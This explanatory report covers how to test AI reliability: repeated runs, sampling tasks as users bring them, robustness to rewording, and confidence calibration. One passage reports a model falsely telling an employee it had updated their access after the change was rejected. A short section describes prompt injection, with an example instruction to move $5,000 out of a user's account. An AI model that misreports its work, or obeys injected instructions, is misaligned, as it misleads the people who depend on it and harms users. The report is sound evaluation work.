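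GPT-6.2 Astra scores almost the same on four tries at one prompt (middle column) as on one try, so its answers hardly vary from run to run. When it fails a prompt, it usually fails every time. Most of its drop to 92.4% in the final column therefore comes from having to succeed on four different prompts, whose wording also varies. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall comes from prompts that a model failed in all six runs and half from prompts it failed in only some.

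Kelly and colleagues argue that the leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they solve nearly every family at least once in 16 draws. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because one success on any of the four prompts counts as solving the family, even if the model fails another prompt every time.

The scores also depend on settings and on how the team treats refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs. Without those refusals, its score on all 16 draws would be 67.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.1% when the team set it to reason briefly and 80.5% when it reasoned at length. The extra reasoning helped greatly with mathematical and symbolic tasks and very little with images.

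The most important limit is that each prompt was included because some model failed it, so 92.4% does not estimate how often GPT-6.2 Astra handles ordinary easy questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so no prompt was chosen because one of those models failed it. Even so, questions that earlier models failed are probably harder for their successors than everyday questions are. People also made mistakes on the benchmark. Individual raters answered 90.8% of the final seeds correctly on a single try, and the team did not test how people do over repeated attempts.

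### When repetition changes the ranking

A buyer who chooses between models by accuracy may choose differently after looking at repeated runs. On the business tasks, GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on a single attempt but second when a model must pass a task on all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 score almost the same on a single attempt, at 66.5% and 65.4%, but Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks all 20 times and GPT-5.4 passed only 128.

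The number of tasks a model passed in every run is safer to compare than the published pass^20 percentages. Li and colleagues use the shortcut formula for pass^20 because the exact one gives zero for any task with fewer than 20 successes, and so separates weaker models poorly. They report 30.6% for GPT-5.4, although it passed only 128 of 507 tasks (25.2%) in every run. For Claude Opus 5, the published figure equals the share of tasks it passed in every run, so the column may mix the two formulas.

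In these runs, another model plays the customer or employee, and its wording varies between attempts. The results therefore reflect some variation in the conversation as well as randomness in the model under test.

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) found similar changes of rank in accounting. Each model filled in 45 audit spreadsheets eight times, using the files of invented companies. A spreadsheet passed only if it met every criterion on a checklist, which had ten on average. Claude Opus 5.5 led, passing 69% of spreadsheets on one run and 44% on all eight. Gemini 3.8 Flash came last of 11 models on one run, at 27.5%, but joint third on all eight, at 18%. Kimi K3 did slightly better on one run, at 29%, but passed no spreadsheet all eight times.

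The middle of this ranking is fragile, because 18% of 45 spreadsheets is eight, and two spreadsheets separate joint third place from seventh. Scores also depend on reasoning effort. Huang and colleagues ran most models at medium effort, where GPT-6 Astra passed 44% of single runs. At maximum effort it passed 71%, more than Claude Opus 5.5 did at medium. A model's reliability figure should therefore be reported with the effort level, which is one of the conditions of use.

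Runs on a single afternoon can't reveal changes that a provider makes later. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) therefore propose that a reliable model should give the same response to the same prompt when it is sent at the same hour on different days. Their benchmark has about 100 short tests, such as naming a bird in a photograph or decoding a cipher. It costs less than $50 to run, so daily testing is affordable.

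Over the last two weeks of August 2026, the daily scores varied enough to change the models' ranking. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August but lost to it on 23 and 26 August. No model's scores rose or fell steadily.

This evidence is suggestive at best. With only one run a day, a tester can't tell a change in the service from the random variation that would also appear between two runs in the same hour. The reported results are also daily accuracy scores, which can stay steady while individual answers change from right to wrong and back. Several runs each day would separate changes in the service from random variation, but would cost several times as much.

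### Sampling tasks as users bring them

Repeated runs show how a model behaves on the tasks in a test. To find out how often its customers will meet a failure, a company also needs to know what they will ask. Zhao sets out how software engineers approach this. They call one unit of use a demand, which might be one complete conversation about a billing dispute. The assessor needs the operational profile, with a probability for each demand, and a rule for deciding whether the system failed. The probability of failure on demand is then:

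PFD = sum over all demands x of P(x) × F(x)

P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x. F(x) is 1 if the system fails on that demand and 0 if it does not. For a model whose output varies from run to run, F(x) is the probability that it fails on that demand. The term "probability of failure on demand" comes from IEC 61508, a safety standard, where it covers only dangerous failures of a safety function, but the arithmetic works for any kind of failure an assessor defines.

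For example, the billing assistant might face three kinds of dispute:

| Dispute | Share of demands | Failure rate | Contribution to PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate charge | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Roaming fee | 30% | 30% | 9.0% |
| Charge after cancellation | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| All disputes | 100% | | 11.2% |

If the test cases are a random sample of real disputes and the system starts afresh for each one, the share of failures in the sample directly estimates the probability of failure on demand (PFD), so an assessor does not have to work out each row separately.

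The profile can affect measured reliability as much as the choice of model does. Zhao cites an evaluation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resemble the easier set and the rest resemble the harder one, the model fails on about 13% of them. If the proportions are reversed, it fails on about 41%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assumed their task mixes for illustration, so their results show how much the failure rate depends on the mix, but not how often the model fails for real users.

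This also shows why pass^k does not predict a long run of failure-free use. It measures repeated success on the same task, whereas users mostly bring different tasks. If four customers bring random tasks to the two models with 50% accuracy, each model has a 50% chance of solving each one, so each completes all four about 6% of the time. The model that always solves the same half does better only when the same task comes up four times. Likewise, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 would complete three random tasks from the business benchmark about 20% and 19% of the time, although their pass^20 scores are far apart.

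Finding the right profile is the difficult part, because company records miss some customers, privacy rules limit what an assessor may see, and people who leave feedback are not typical customers. Zhao suggests giving a range where the exact frequencies are unknown. For example, suppose the assistant handles only duplicate charges and roaming fees, at the failure rates in the table. If roaming fees make up between 5% and 20% of disputes, the PFD lies between 3.4% and 7.6%.

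The estimate also holds only for the version of the service that was tested, including its instructions and the documents it can search, and only while customers keep asking for the same things. A new roaming tariff, for example, could suddenly change the mix of disputes.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Both procedures depend on what counts as a failure, and changing that criterion can affect the result more than changing the model. On the audit tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 met 96% of the checklist items but produced a fully correct spreadsheet only 69% of the time. The 96% might matter to a firm that has an accountant correct every spreadsheet, but the 69% is more relevant to one that plans to use them unchecked. Even the 69% may be too high, because the checklist covers only part of each spreadsheet.

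Zhao uses a customer-support model as an example. The assessor has to decide whether handing a customer to human staff is a success and how bad an error must be to count as a failure. Failures of level three or higher on a severity scale could include giving materially wrong billing advice, disclosing private account details, and telling customers that a problem is solved when it is not. An awkward phrase would fall below that level. The claim then concerns the probability of a failure of level three or higher in one conversation, for a named group of customers and a fixed version of the service.

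Even when the criterion is clear, someone or something has to apply it. Engineers call this the oracle. It can be a database check, a panel of people or another model, and it can be wrong. Human raters disagree with each other, and models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers and answers like their own.

The business benchmark's checks compare the final state of the database with the correct one. This is better than reading the conversation, because a model can say it made a change when it didn't. In one case, an employee asked for permission to edit records in an internal application. The software rejected the change with an error message, but the model told the employee that it had updated their access. Other failures can also look like successes. Li and colleagues examined about 80,000 failed attempts and found that in 81% of them the model had changed something in the system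 and ended the conversation normally, so a tester who looked only for those signs would have passed those attempts.

The database check has the opposite weakness. It doesn't cover the model's messages in 477 of the 507 tasks, so a model could make the right change, describe it wrongly to the customer and still pass. Under Zhao's example criterion, a false report of success is a serious failure, so a company that adopted that criterion would need to check the conversation as well as the database.

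### Finding faults and estimating how often they matter

Testers often also want to find faults so that developers can fix them. Difficult and unusual tasks are best for this, because systems mostly succeed at ordinary ones. But a system's failure rate on difficult tasks does not show how often it will fail at ordinary ones.

A program with hundreds of known faults can be more reliable than one with a handful, because faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures. According to Zhao, a 1984 IBM study by Adams of nine large software products found that about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use, on average. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent 100/5,000, or 0.02, failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2 failures a year, ten times as many.

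Rare faults matter more to a provider than to any one user. If a fault affects one conversation in a million, most customers will never encounter it, but a company that handles a million conversations a day will see it about once a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the failure does, which a failure rate does not measure.

*Humanity's First Exam* is mostly a tool for finding faults. Errors in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, which shows developers a weakness but not how much it affects a particular user. A company whose customers send only text would be largely unaffected, while one that processes photographs of damaged cars should be worried.

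Testers can sometimes use the same results for both purposes if they know how their selection differs from real use. Suppose roaming fees are 10% of real disputes and duplicate charges the other 90%, but a tester runs 500 of each because roaming fees cause more trouble. The assistant fails 150 roaming disputes and 10 duplicate charges, which is 16% of all the tests. Weighting the two failure rates by their real shares gives 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2%, or 4.8%. Weighting works only for the kinds of dispute that the tester included, because the others have no measured failure rate. It also can't be applied to *Humanity's First Exam*, because nobody knows how often each sort of question occurs in a given company's work or how the filtering changed the exam's difficulty.

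### Errors that users can anticipate

Zhou and colleagues used the word in another sense in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They asked whether people can predict where a model will go wrong. By that standard, a model that fails only on questions people find hard, or that declines to answer when it does not know, may be more reliable than a more accurate one whose errors are unpredictable.

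One study sorted answers from models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families into correct, incorrect and avoidant, meaning that the model declined or evaded the question. According to Zhao's summary, models adapted to follow instructions were right more often, and their answers varied less with the wording of the prompt. But they also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible. People who checked the answers overlooked some errors, particularly on difficult questions.

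Those models are now several generations old, but the tasks that are hard for newer models still differ from those that are hard for people. Kelly and colleagues compared people and newer models across 19 kinds of task and found a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worst on the tasks people did best on. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but were among the tasks the models did worst on. Kelly and colleagues chose all the questions to make models fail, so the correlation may be weaker for ordinary questions. Still, how easy a task looks to a user is a poor guide to whether a model will do it correctly.

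There is less evidence on whether models have become better at warning users when they may be wrong. In the same benchmark, only 4% of wrong answers were noncommittal. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the prompts they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The team did not count how often the models hedged on correct answers, so these figures do not show whether hedging is a useful warning of error.

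Users may also be able to anticipate errors from the kind of task. Since most of the failures involved images, a company could have staff check every answer that depends on an image, however simple the question seems. This requires failure rates for each kind of task, which an average over a whole benchmark does not provide.

### Choosing a procedure for the decision

The choice of test depends mainly on what will happen when the model fails and on whether the same task will come back.

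| Decision | Test | Figure to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| What to fix before release | Difficult and unusual tasks, with repeats | A list of failures, without an overall rate |
| Whether to leave one recurring job unattended, such as a nightly report | Repeated runs of that job | pass^k, where k is the number of runs between human checks |
| Whether to let a model retry until software accepts the result | Repeated runs with the same software check | pass@k, and the cost of k attempts |
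| Whether to offer a service to customers | A random sample of real demands | Probability of failure on demand |
| Which cases to send to human staff | Representative tasks, each run several times | Success rate for each kind of task |

The row on retries needs careful reading because benchmarks make retrying look safer than it is. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the business tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but Li and colleagues restored the database before each attempt. A real company can't undo a refund to the wrong customer so easily. A high pass@k is useful for writing software, where failed attempts can be discarded, but much less useful for work that changes records or moves money.

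Testers also have to divide a limited number of runs between new tasks and repeats. A tester who has 1,000 runs and wants to estimate the failure rate in use will usually learn more from 1,000 different disputes than from 50 disputes run 20 times each, because repeats of one dispute reveal little about the others. Repeats are worthwhile when the same job will recur, or when the tester needs to know whether a failure is consistent or due to chance. A sensible compromise for the billing assistant is to run a large random sample of disputes once each, then repeat the ones it failed and a smaller random selection of those it passed.

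## Testing robustness to changed inputs and conditions

In a robustness test, the tester changes something on purpose and compares the results before and after, whereas repeated runs and representative samples leave the task unchanged. The change might be to a customer's wording, the pool of loan applicants, or the software the model depends on. A model that performs well after one of these changes may fail after another.

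### What a robustness claim has to specify

The philosophical account of robustness that Tamponi and colleagues draw on works well as a template for robustness claims. It defines robustness as the relative stability of a target (robustness of what) under interventions on a modifier (robustness to what). A complete claim also needs a range, the set of changes it covers, and a tolerance, the largest acceptable change in the target.

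The table fills in the form for four common kinds of test. The limits in it are only illustrative.

| Kind of change | Target | Modifier | Range | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | The loan classifier's label | Fields that an applicant can falsify | Any two fields, each by up to 10% | No correct rejection becomes an approval |
| Natural distribution shift | The loan classifier's accuracy | The population of applicants | From a boom to a recession | A fall of three percentage points |
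| Rephrased prompts | The billing assistant's decision on a refund | The customer's wording | Any natural wording of the same facts | One decision in 100 goes from right to wrong |
| Faults in tools | The share of disputes handled correctly | Responses from the account database | Up to two timeouts in a conversation | A fall of five percentage points |

In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) describe an adversarial attack as a search for an altered input that is within a set distance of a valid one but gets a different output. Distance can mean the number of values changed or the largest change to any one value. On a loan application, the first measure would limit how many fields an applicant falsifies, and the second would limit how far each field is from the truth. A classifier may withstand small changes to every field and still fail when one field changes a lot.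 Certified robustness is a guarantee that the label stays the same for every input within a certain range, including untested ones.

Tocchetti and colleagues give noise in low-light photographs as an example of a natural shift. In the table's example, the bank can't test the same people in both a boom and a recession, so it has to compare two different groups of applicants and can't count individual labels that went from right to wrong.

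A recession can also lower accuracy just by changing the mix of applicants, as a different mix of disputes did for the billing assistant. If the classifier is more accurate for people who repay than for people who default, it will make more mistakes when more people default, even if its accuracy for each group stays the same. The bank therefore needs separate figures for the two groups to tell whether the classifier has become worse at identifying defaulters or there are just more of them.

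A fault in a tool may change the right response even though the customer's message stays the same. If the refund system is down for the whole conversation, no assistant can issue the refund, and the correct outcome might be to explain the delay and pass the case to staff. The tester has to write down the correct outcome before the run. Otherwise, the assistant will lose marks for failures it couldn't have avoided.

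*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, has separate terms for robustness to engineered attacks, infrastructure failures, operating environments and instructions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) groups paraphrases, formatting changes, tool failures and mild shifts under a single question about how performance changes. That question is a useful reminder of what to test, but the results for each type of change should stay separate because different failures can need different fixes. For example, retrying a request may fix a timeout but not a misread message. An average can also hide a serious weakness, since scores of 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.60 average 0.90.

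### Choosing changes and checking them

The tester must still know the right answer after making a change. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword problems from three benchmarks, then had a second model check whether a reader who had never seen the original would reach the same answer. This rule allows changing "30 minutes" to "half an hour", but not "8 days" to "72 hours".

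In one of their problems, the correct answer is the total thickness of four books, 188 mm. Making the request more polite or placing the books in an artist's studio doesn't change the answer, and the model Phi-4 solved both versions. When the problem was reworded as a series of smaller questions, Phi-4 replied that it did not have enough information.

The checks on reworded prompts can be stricter. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used Gemini 3.8 Flash to reword 285 prompts. Two judges then assessed whether each rewording kept the meaning, kept the task's constraints, was natural English and differed substantially from the original. The test kept only the 262 rewordings that both judges passed on all four criteria. The researchers also read 50 of the rewordings themselves and found none that changed the meaning.

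Even a few rewordings that accidentally change the question can distort a result. If 2% of rewordings do this, about 15% of tasks with eight rewordings will have at least one. This has little effect on an average score, but a tester who requires success on every version will mark many of those tasks as failures.

Thakur and colleagues did not measure whether people agreed with their automatic checks, but they repeated the study with other models as writer, checker and grader. The ranking of models by fragility barely changed, though the share of problems on which a model lost a correct answer fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the exact figures.

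Once the changes pass the checks, the tester runs the original and changed versions with the same model, settings and grading. It is best to run the original at least twice, because some answers will differ by chance even when nothing has changed.

### Comparing results before and after

Four measures are common:

- average accuracy = correct answers ÷ all answers, over every task and version
- worst-case accuracy = share of tasks that the model gets right in every version
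- best-case accuracy = share of tasks that the model gets right in at least one version
- clamped ratio = accuracy after the change ÷ accuracy before it, or 1 if the result is above 1

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the clamped ratio separately for tool faults, changes to the environment and paraphrased prompts. The clamp means a model gets no extra credit for doing better after a change.

The ratio is simple but can mislead. A model that stays at 50% accuracy scores a perfect 1.00, while one that falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.90 despite still being much more accurate. The ratio also understates losses when accuracy starts near 100%. A fall from 99% to 90% scores 0.91, slightly better than the fall from 90% to 81%, even though the number of failures rises tenfold.

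Gains and losses on individual tasks can also cancel out. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 tasks right before a change and 80 right after it, so the ratio of the two accuracies is 1.00. If 15 answers went from right to wrong and 15 others went from wrong to right, the model got only 65 tasks right both times, so its worst-case accuracy over the two versions is 65%.

But the change may not have caused those flips. A model with an 80% chance of solving each task on any run would produce about 16 flips in each direction if the tester ran the original prompts twice. So the tester needs a second run of the originals. Only flips beyond the number found between the two original runs are evidence that the change had an effect.

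Chance also lowers the clamped ratio, because the clamp reduces ratios above 1 to 1 but leaves those below 1 unchanged. On a test of 100 tasks, the same model would average about 0.97 even if the change made no difference, so a ratio of 0.97 on a small test is not a sign of a problem. It is safer to publish both accuracies and the number of flips in each direction, and to treat the ratio as a summary of them.

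### How much wording matters

Early tests of prompt wording found large effects. Zhao cites a 2024 paper in which Sclar and colleagues took prompts containing a few solved examples and changed their format but not their meaning. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is an extreme for a model that is now very old. As Zhao points out, it also doesn't show how often users would encounter the bad formats.

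*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) tested 13 models on rewordings of questions from four benchmarks. An automatic check assessed whether the rewordings kept the original meaning, and people who compared about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed with it in 92% to 98% of cases. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, but the answers to individual questions were much less stable. The table shows some results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

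| Model | Original wording | Average over wordings | Any wording | All wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B, with extended reasoning | 81.8% | 80.3% | 87.6% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 28.8% | 29.6% | 51.0% | 13.1% |

Changes cancelled out in a real case with LLaMA-3 8B, which answered 114 of 396 questions correctly in their original wording. When Faghih and colleagues instead scored each question by the model's most common result across all its wordings, 24 of those 114 were no longer correct and 24 others had become correct, so the score stayed at 28.8%.

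Faghih and colleagues interpret success on at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but doesn't always retrieve it. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess the right answer to an open question. This is convincing for a question about an obscure name or date, but less so for one with only two or three plausible answers, because each new wording gives the model another chance to guess correctly. Accuracy on all wordings is more useful to a company whose customers won't rephrase a question until the answer is right.

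The models gave their most probable answer each time, which removes most but not all of the randomness. In an October follow-up, reported in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording matters more than chance. Four models answered questions from three benchmarks in seven wordings, with five repeats of each wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to the same question were more likely to be split, with one right and one wrong, when the wordings differed than when they were the same. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the answers were split in 6.6% of comparisons within the same wording and 17.2% of comparisons between wordings.

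Pass^k is usually measured by repeating an identical prompt, so it can overstate how reliably a system handles the same request when customers word it differently. In the October study, the chance of five successes in a row was up to 11.3 points lower with five different wordings than with five repeats of one wording.

Wording can also change which of two models looks better. The larger part of the October study covered more than 20 models and included a benchmark on calling software tools. On that benchmark, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly the same average accuracy across wordings. GPT-5.4-Mini led by 9.6 points when a model had to succeed on all five wordings, but trailed by 6.8 points when one success was enough. These two criteria ranked the models in opposite orders in about half of the 118 pairs with nearly equal averages.

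Thakur and colleagues report a much wider range. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, 99.2% in at least one wording and only 38.2% in every wording. The range is wide partly because they used about 20 rewordings per problem, and worst-case accuracy can fall but not rise as a tester adds wordings. If a model had an independent 95% chance of solving each wording, it would solve all of eight wordings 66% of the time and all of 20 only 36% of the time. A worst-case figure therefore means little without the number of wordings tested.

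They also found that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while the weakest often gain more than they lose. This is partly because strong models have less room to improve. Phi-4 could gain at most 6.6 points on those problems but could lose up to 93.4.

There is less evidence on the newest models, but it is more encouraging. One sign is GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% on the four-prompt families of *Humanity's First Exam*. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* tested whether rewording changed how often a model put a particular subject first, and found no statistically reliable shift in any of four models. The paper limits this conclusion to the rewordings it used, and the result can't rule out a small effect.

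### Deliberate attacks

An attacker looks for inputs that make the model fail, so results from ordinary rewordings don't transfer to attacks. One common attack on models that use tools is prompt injection, where the attacker inserts their own instruction into the model's input. *Defining AI Agents* gives the example of an instruction to transfer $5,000 out of the user's bank account.

AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection attacks, measures the share of ordinary tasks that a model completes without an attack, the share it completes during one, and how often the attacker succeeds. All three measures are necessary because a model that refused every request would block every attack but complete no tasks.

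Other attacks pressure a model to back down from what it has said. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested four open-weight models this way. They gave way at least partly in 21% to 68% of cases and completely in 1% to 18%, depending on the model and the conditions compared. The results for Mistral Small 3.1 varied especially widely, from 21% in one comparison to 66% in another. A single score for resistance to pressure would hide this variation, so a claim has to name the attack as well as the model.

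Even then, the claim covers only the attacks someone tried. Zhao notes that attackers can adapt their inputs to a system's defences, so the frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to future ones. A security claim needs an argument about the worst an attacker with stated knowledge and access could do.

### The ways users phrase a request

Worst-case accuracy treats every version of a request alike, including versions that hardly anyone would write. The studies of rewording also weight all versions equally in their averages. To know how often wording will cause failures, a company needs to weight each version by how often its customers use it.

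Zhao's term for the weighted figure is local probabilistic robustness. It is the probability that a system meets its requirement over the ways in which a given group of users really expresses one request. For a request d:

local probabilistic robustness of d = sum over all phrasings x of K(x | d) × S(x)

K(x | d) is the share of users with request d who phrase it as x, and S(x) is the probability that the system succeeds on that phrasing. For example, customers might report a duplicate charge to the billing assistant in three ways:

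| Type of message | Share of messages | Success rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and plain | 70% | 99% | 69.3% |
| Long, with other complaints mixed in | 25% | 96% | 24.0% |
| In a mixture of two languages | 5% | 60% | 3.0% |
| All messages | 100% | | 96.3% |

A tester who tried only the plain message would expect 99% success, and one who weighted the three types equally would expect 85%, but customers would experience a different rate from either.

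The shares are hard to estimate. Zhao suggests looking at how past users edited their messages, collecting naturally occurring alternatives, and asking people to express a request in their own words. Picking sentences that a computer scores as similar is not enough, because similar sentences can ask for different things. If the shares are uncertain, the company can calculate a range, as it would for an uncertain mix of disputes, and rely on the lower end.

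Local probabilistic robustness also shows when a reliability figure already accounts for robustness. If the company tests a random sample of real messages, the sample contains awkward phrasings in their true proportions, so the measured failure rate of 3.7% already includes the failures they cause. Lowering the reliability figure for poor robustness would count those failures twice. For instance, multiplying the 96.3% success rate by 96.3/99, where 99% is the success rate on plain messages, would give about 94%, which is too low.

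The company needs a separate test of wording if its operational profile records only that a customer reported a duplicate charge, and the tester wrote one standard message for each such report. The measured failure rate would be 1%, and the data would not show that this was too low.

A separate claim is also needed for attackers and for conditions that the sample doesn't contain, such as a database fault that hasn't happened yet or a new group of customers. An attacker could write in two languages every time, so that the assistant succeeds 60% of the time, and then look for inputs that it handles even worse.

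### When the answer should change

A system's answer should stay the same only when the change doesn't affect which answer is right. Suppose the telephone company refunds unwanted subscriptions within 30 days. The billing assistant should grant a refund for a charge from 29 days ago however the customer describes it, but refuse one if the charge is 31 days old. An assistant that ignored dates and always granted the refund would get a perfect score on a test that only reworded requests.

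A tester can catch this with pairs of cases that differ in one relevant fact, counting a pair as passed only if both answers are right. The assistant that ignores dates would fail every pair with one date before the deadline and one after it. The loan classifier that labels everyone "likely to repay" would fail every pair in which one applicant repays and the other defaults.

A fair test of whether a model keeps its correct answers under pressure also includes corrections that the model should accept. Otherwise, a model that never changed its answer would pass, even though it would reject a customer's valid correction.

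Sometimes a changed input should change one part of the output but not another. If a customer asks for a refund in Spanish instead of English, the reply should probably be in Spanish, but the refund decision should stay the same. The tester therefore has to compare the decisions and ignore the wording of the replies.

Whether a robustness test requires stable accuracy or stable labels matters most when the world changes. Someone with a given income and debt may be a good credit risk in a boom and a bad one in a recession. The loan classifier would have to change that person's label to stay accurate, which may require new training data or an extra input on the state of the economy. A bank that tested only whether labels stayed the same would count this correction as a loss of robustness.

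## Testing confidence as an estimate that the answer is correct

A failure rate describes a whole stream of tasks, but a company also has to decide which individual outputs to act on and which to check. Prediction confidence should help because it gives each output its own number. An evaluator tests these numbers against answers already marked right or wrong, but first has to find out how the numbers were produced, because different methods estimate the chance of different events.

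### Where the number comes from

| Source | How an evaluator gets it | The event it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier's output probability | Reads it from the model's output | This label is right for this input |
| A language model's token probabilities | Multiplies the probabilities of the pieces of text in the answer | The model writes exactly this text |
| A stated percentage | Asks the model how sure it is | The answer is correct, as the model puts it in words |
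| Agreement among samples | Repeats the task and counts how often the commonest answer appears | Another run gives the same answer |
| A separate predictor | Trains a small model on the main model's internal state and its past results | Whatever the past results recorded |

A classifier computes a raw score for each label, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. When the loan classifier gives "likely to repay" a probability of 0.9, that probability is about repayment, the event the bank cares about, but it may be far from the true repayment rate.

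Multiplying a language model's probabilities for successive tokens (words or parts of words) gives the chance that it writes a particular string of text, not the chance that the text's claim is true. For example, the billing assistant might write "You were charged twice" with probability 0.5 and "This is a duplicate charge" with probability 0.4. Both sentences make the same claim, so the assistant makes it at least 90% of the time, but none of these figures measures how often the claim is true.

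*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an extreme case. A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday might sensibly assign equal probability to each of 365 dates. But if it then has to give a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365.

The easiest way to obtain a model's confidence is to have it state a percentage in words, because this requires no access to the model's internals. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that the percentage is just more generated text, and that models have learned how people express confidence rather than how often their own answers are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this some support. It reports that models contain well-calibrated information about their accuracy, which a simple linear predictor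 can read, but that the percentages they state depend on a different and almost unrelated pattern of internal activity.

Papers use different names for agreement among samples. If the billing assistant handles the same dispute ten times and grants a refund in eight, some papers would report a confidence of 0.8, while others would count this towards consistency or reliability. Agreement is often a useful sign that an answer is correct, because guesses tend to vary, but an assistant that makes the same mistake every time would get a confidence of 1.0.

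Kadavath and colleagues studied two other kinds of number in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. P(IK), short for "I know", predicts the share of the model's sampled answers to a question that will be correct, and it usually comes from an extra component trained on top of the model. For models that reason before they answer, *CALIBER* (2026) similarly distinguishes confidence stated before the reasoning, which concerns whether the model can solve the question, from confidence stated afterwards, which concerns whether its answer is correct.

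### Three scores for the same answers

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, from a 1950 paper on rain forecasts, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

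- ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|
- AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer
- Brier score = sum over answers of (confidence − outcome)² ÷ number of answers

For ECE and the Brier score, 0 is perfect and lower is better. For AUROC, 1 is perfect and random scores would give 0.5.

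Suppose two versions of the billing assistant each get 80 disputes right and 20 wrong. Version A reports a confidence of 0.8 every time. Version B reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | \|0.8 − 0.8\| = 0 | 0.8 × \|1 − 0.6\| + 0.2 × \|0 − 0.5\| = 0.42 |
| AUROC | 0.5 (every pair is tied) | 1.0 (the right answer always scores higher) |
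| Brier score | 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 | 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.178 |

Version A does better on both ECE and the Brier score, although its confidence can't help anyone find an error. If a company used version B and checked every dispute scored below 0.55, it would find all 20 errors.

Version B is also easy to repair. If the same pattern holds on new disputes, the company can replace 0.6 with 1 and 0.5 with 0, which makes all three scores perfect. No such replacement can help version A, because its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

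Guo and colleagues compared repairs of this kind in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which reported that calibration was getting worse even as classifiers made fewer errors. The simplest method they tested, temperature scaling, divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one number, the temperature, which is chosen using data kept out of training. With two labels and a temperature of 2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. The favoured label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

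The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a true chance q of being right, the expected score is lowest when the model reports exactly q, so a model can't improve its expected score by reporting a more extreme or more moderate confidence. ECE lacks this property, and a model can score well on it by reporting its average accuracy every time, as version A does.

But the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95 scores 0.0475, while one that is right 60% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, so a gap in Brier scores doesn't show that one model is better calibrated than the other.

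| Use of the confidence score | Quality that matters most | Score to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can check 50 cases a day and want the likeliest errors | Discrimination | AUROC |
| The bank multiplies the chance of default by the size of the loan | Calibration | ECE, for each group of applicants |
| A developer compares two sets of confidence scores for the same answers | Both together | Brier score |

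### Deciding when to answer and when to defer

A company can let the model act when its confidence is above a threshold and defer the remaining cases to staff. The best threshold depends on what errors and staff reviews cost. Suppose a wrong decision by the billing assistant costs $40, and a staff member can settle any dispute correctly for $5. Deferring is cheaper when the expected cost of an error, (1 − confidence) × $40, is more than $5, so the threshold is 0.875.

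| Confidence | Disputes | Errors by the assistant | Cost if the assistant decides | Cost if staff decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 30 | $1,200 | $3,000 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 60 | $2,400 | $1,500 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 45 | $1,800 | $500 |

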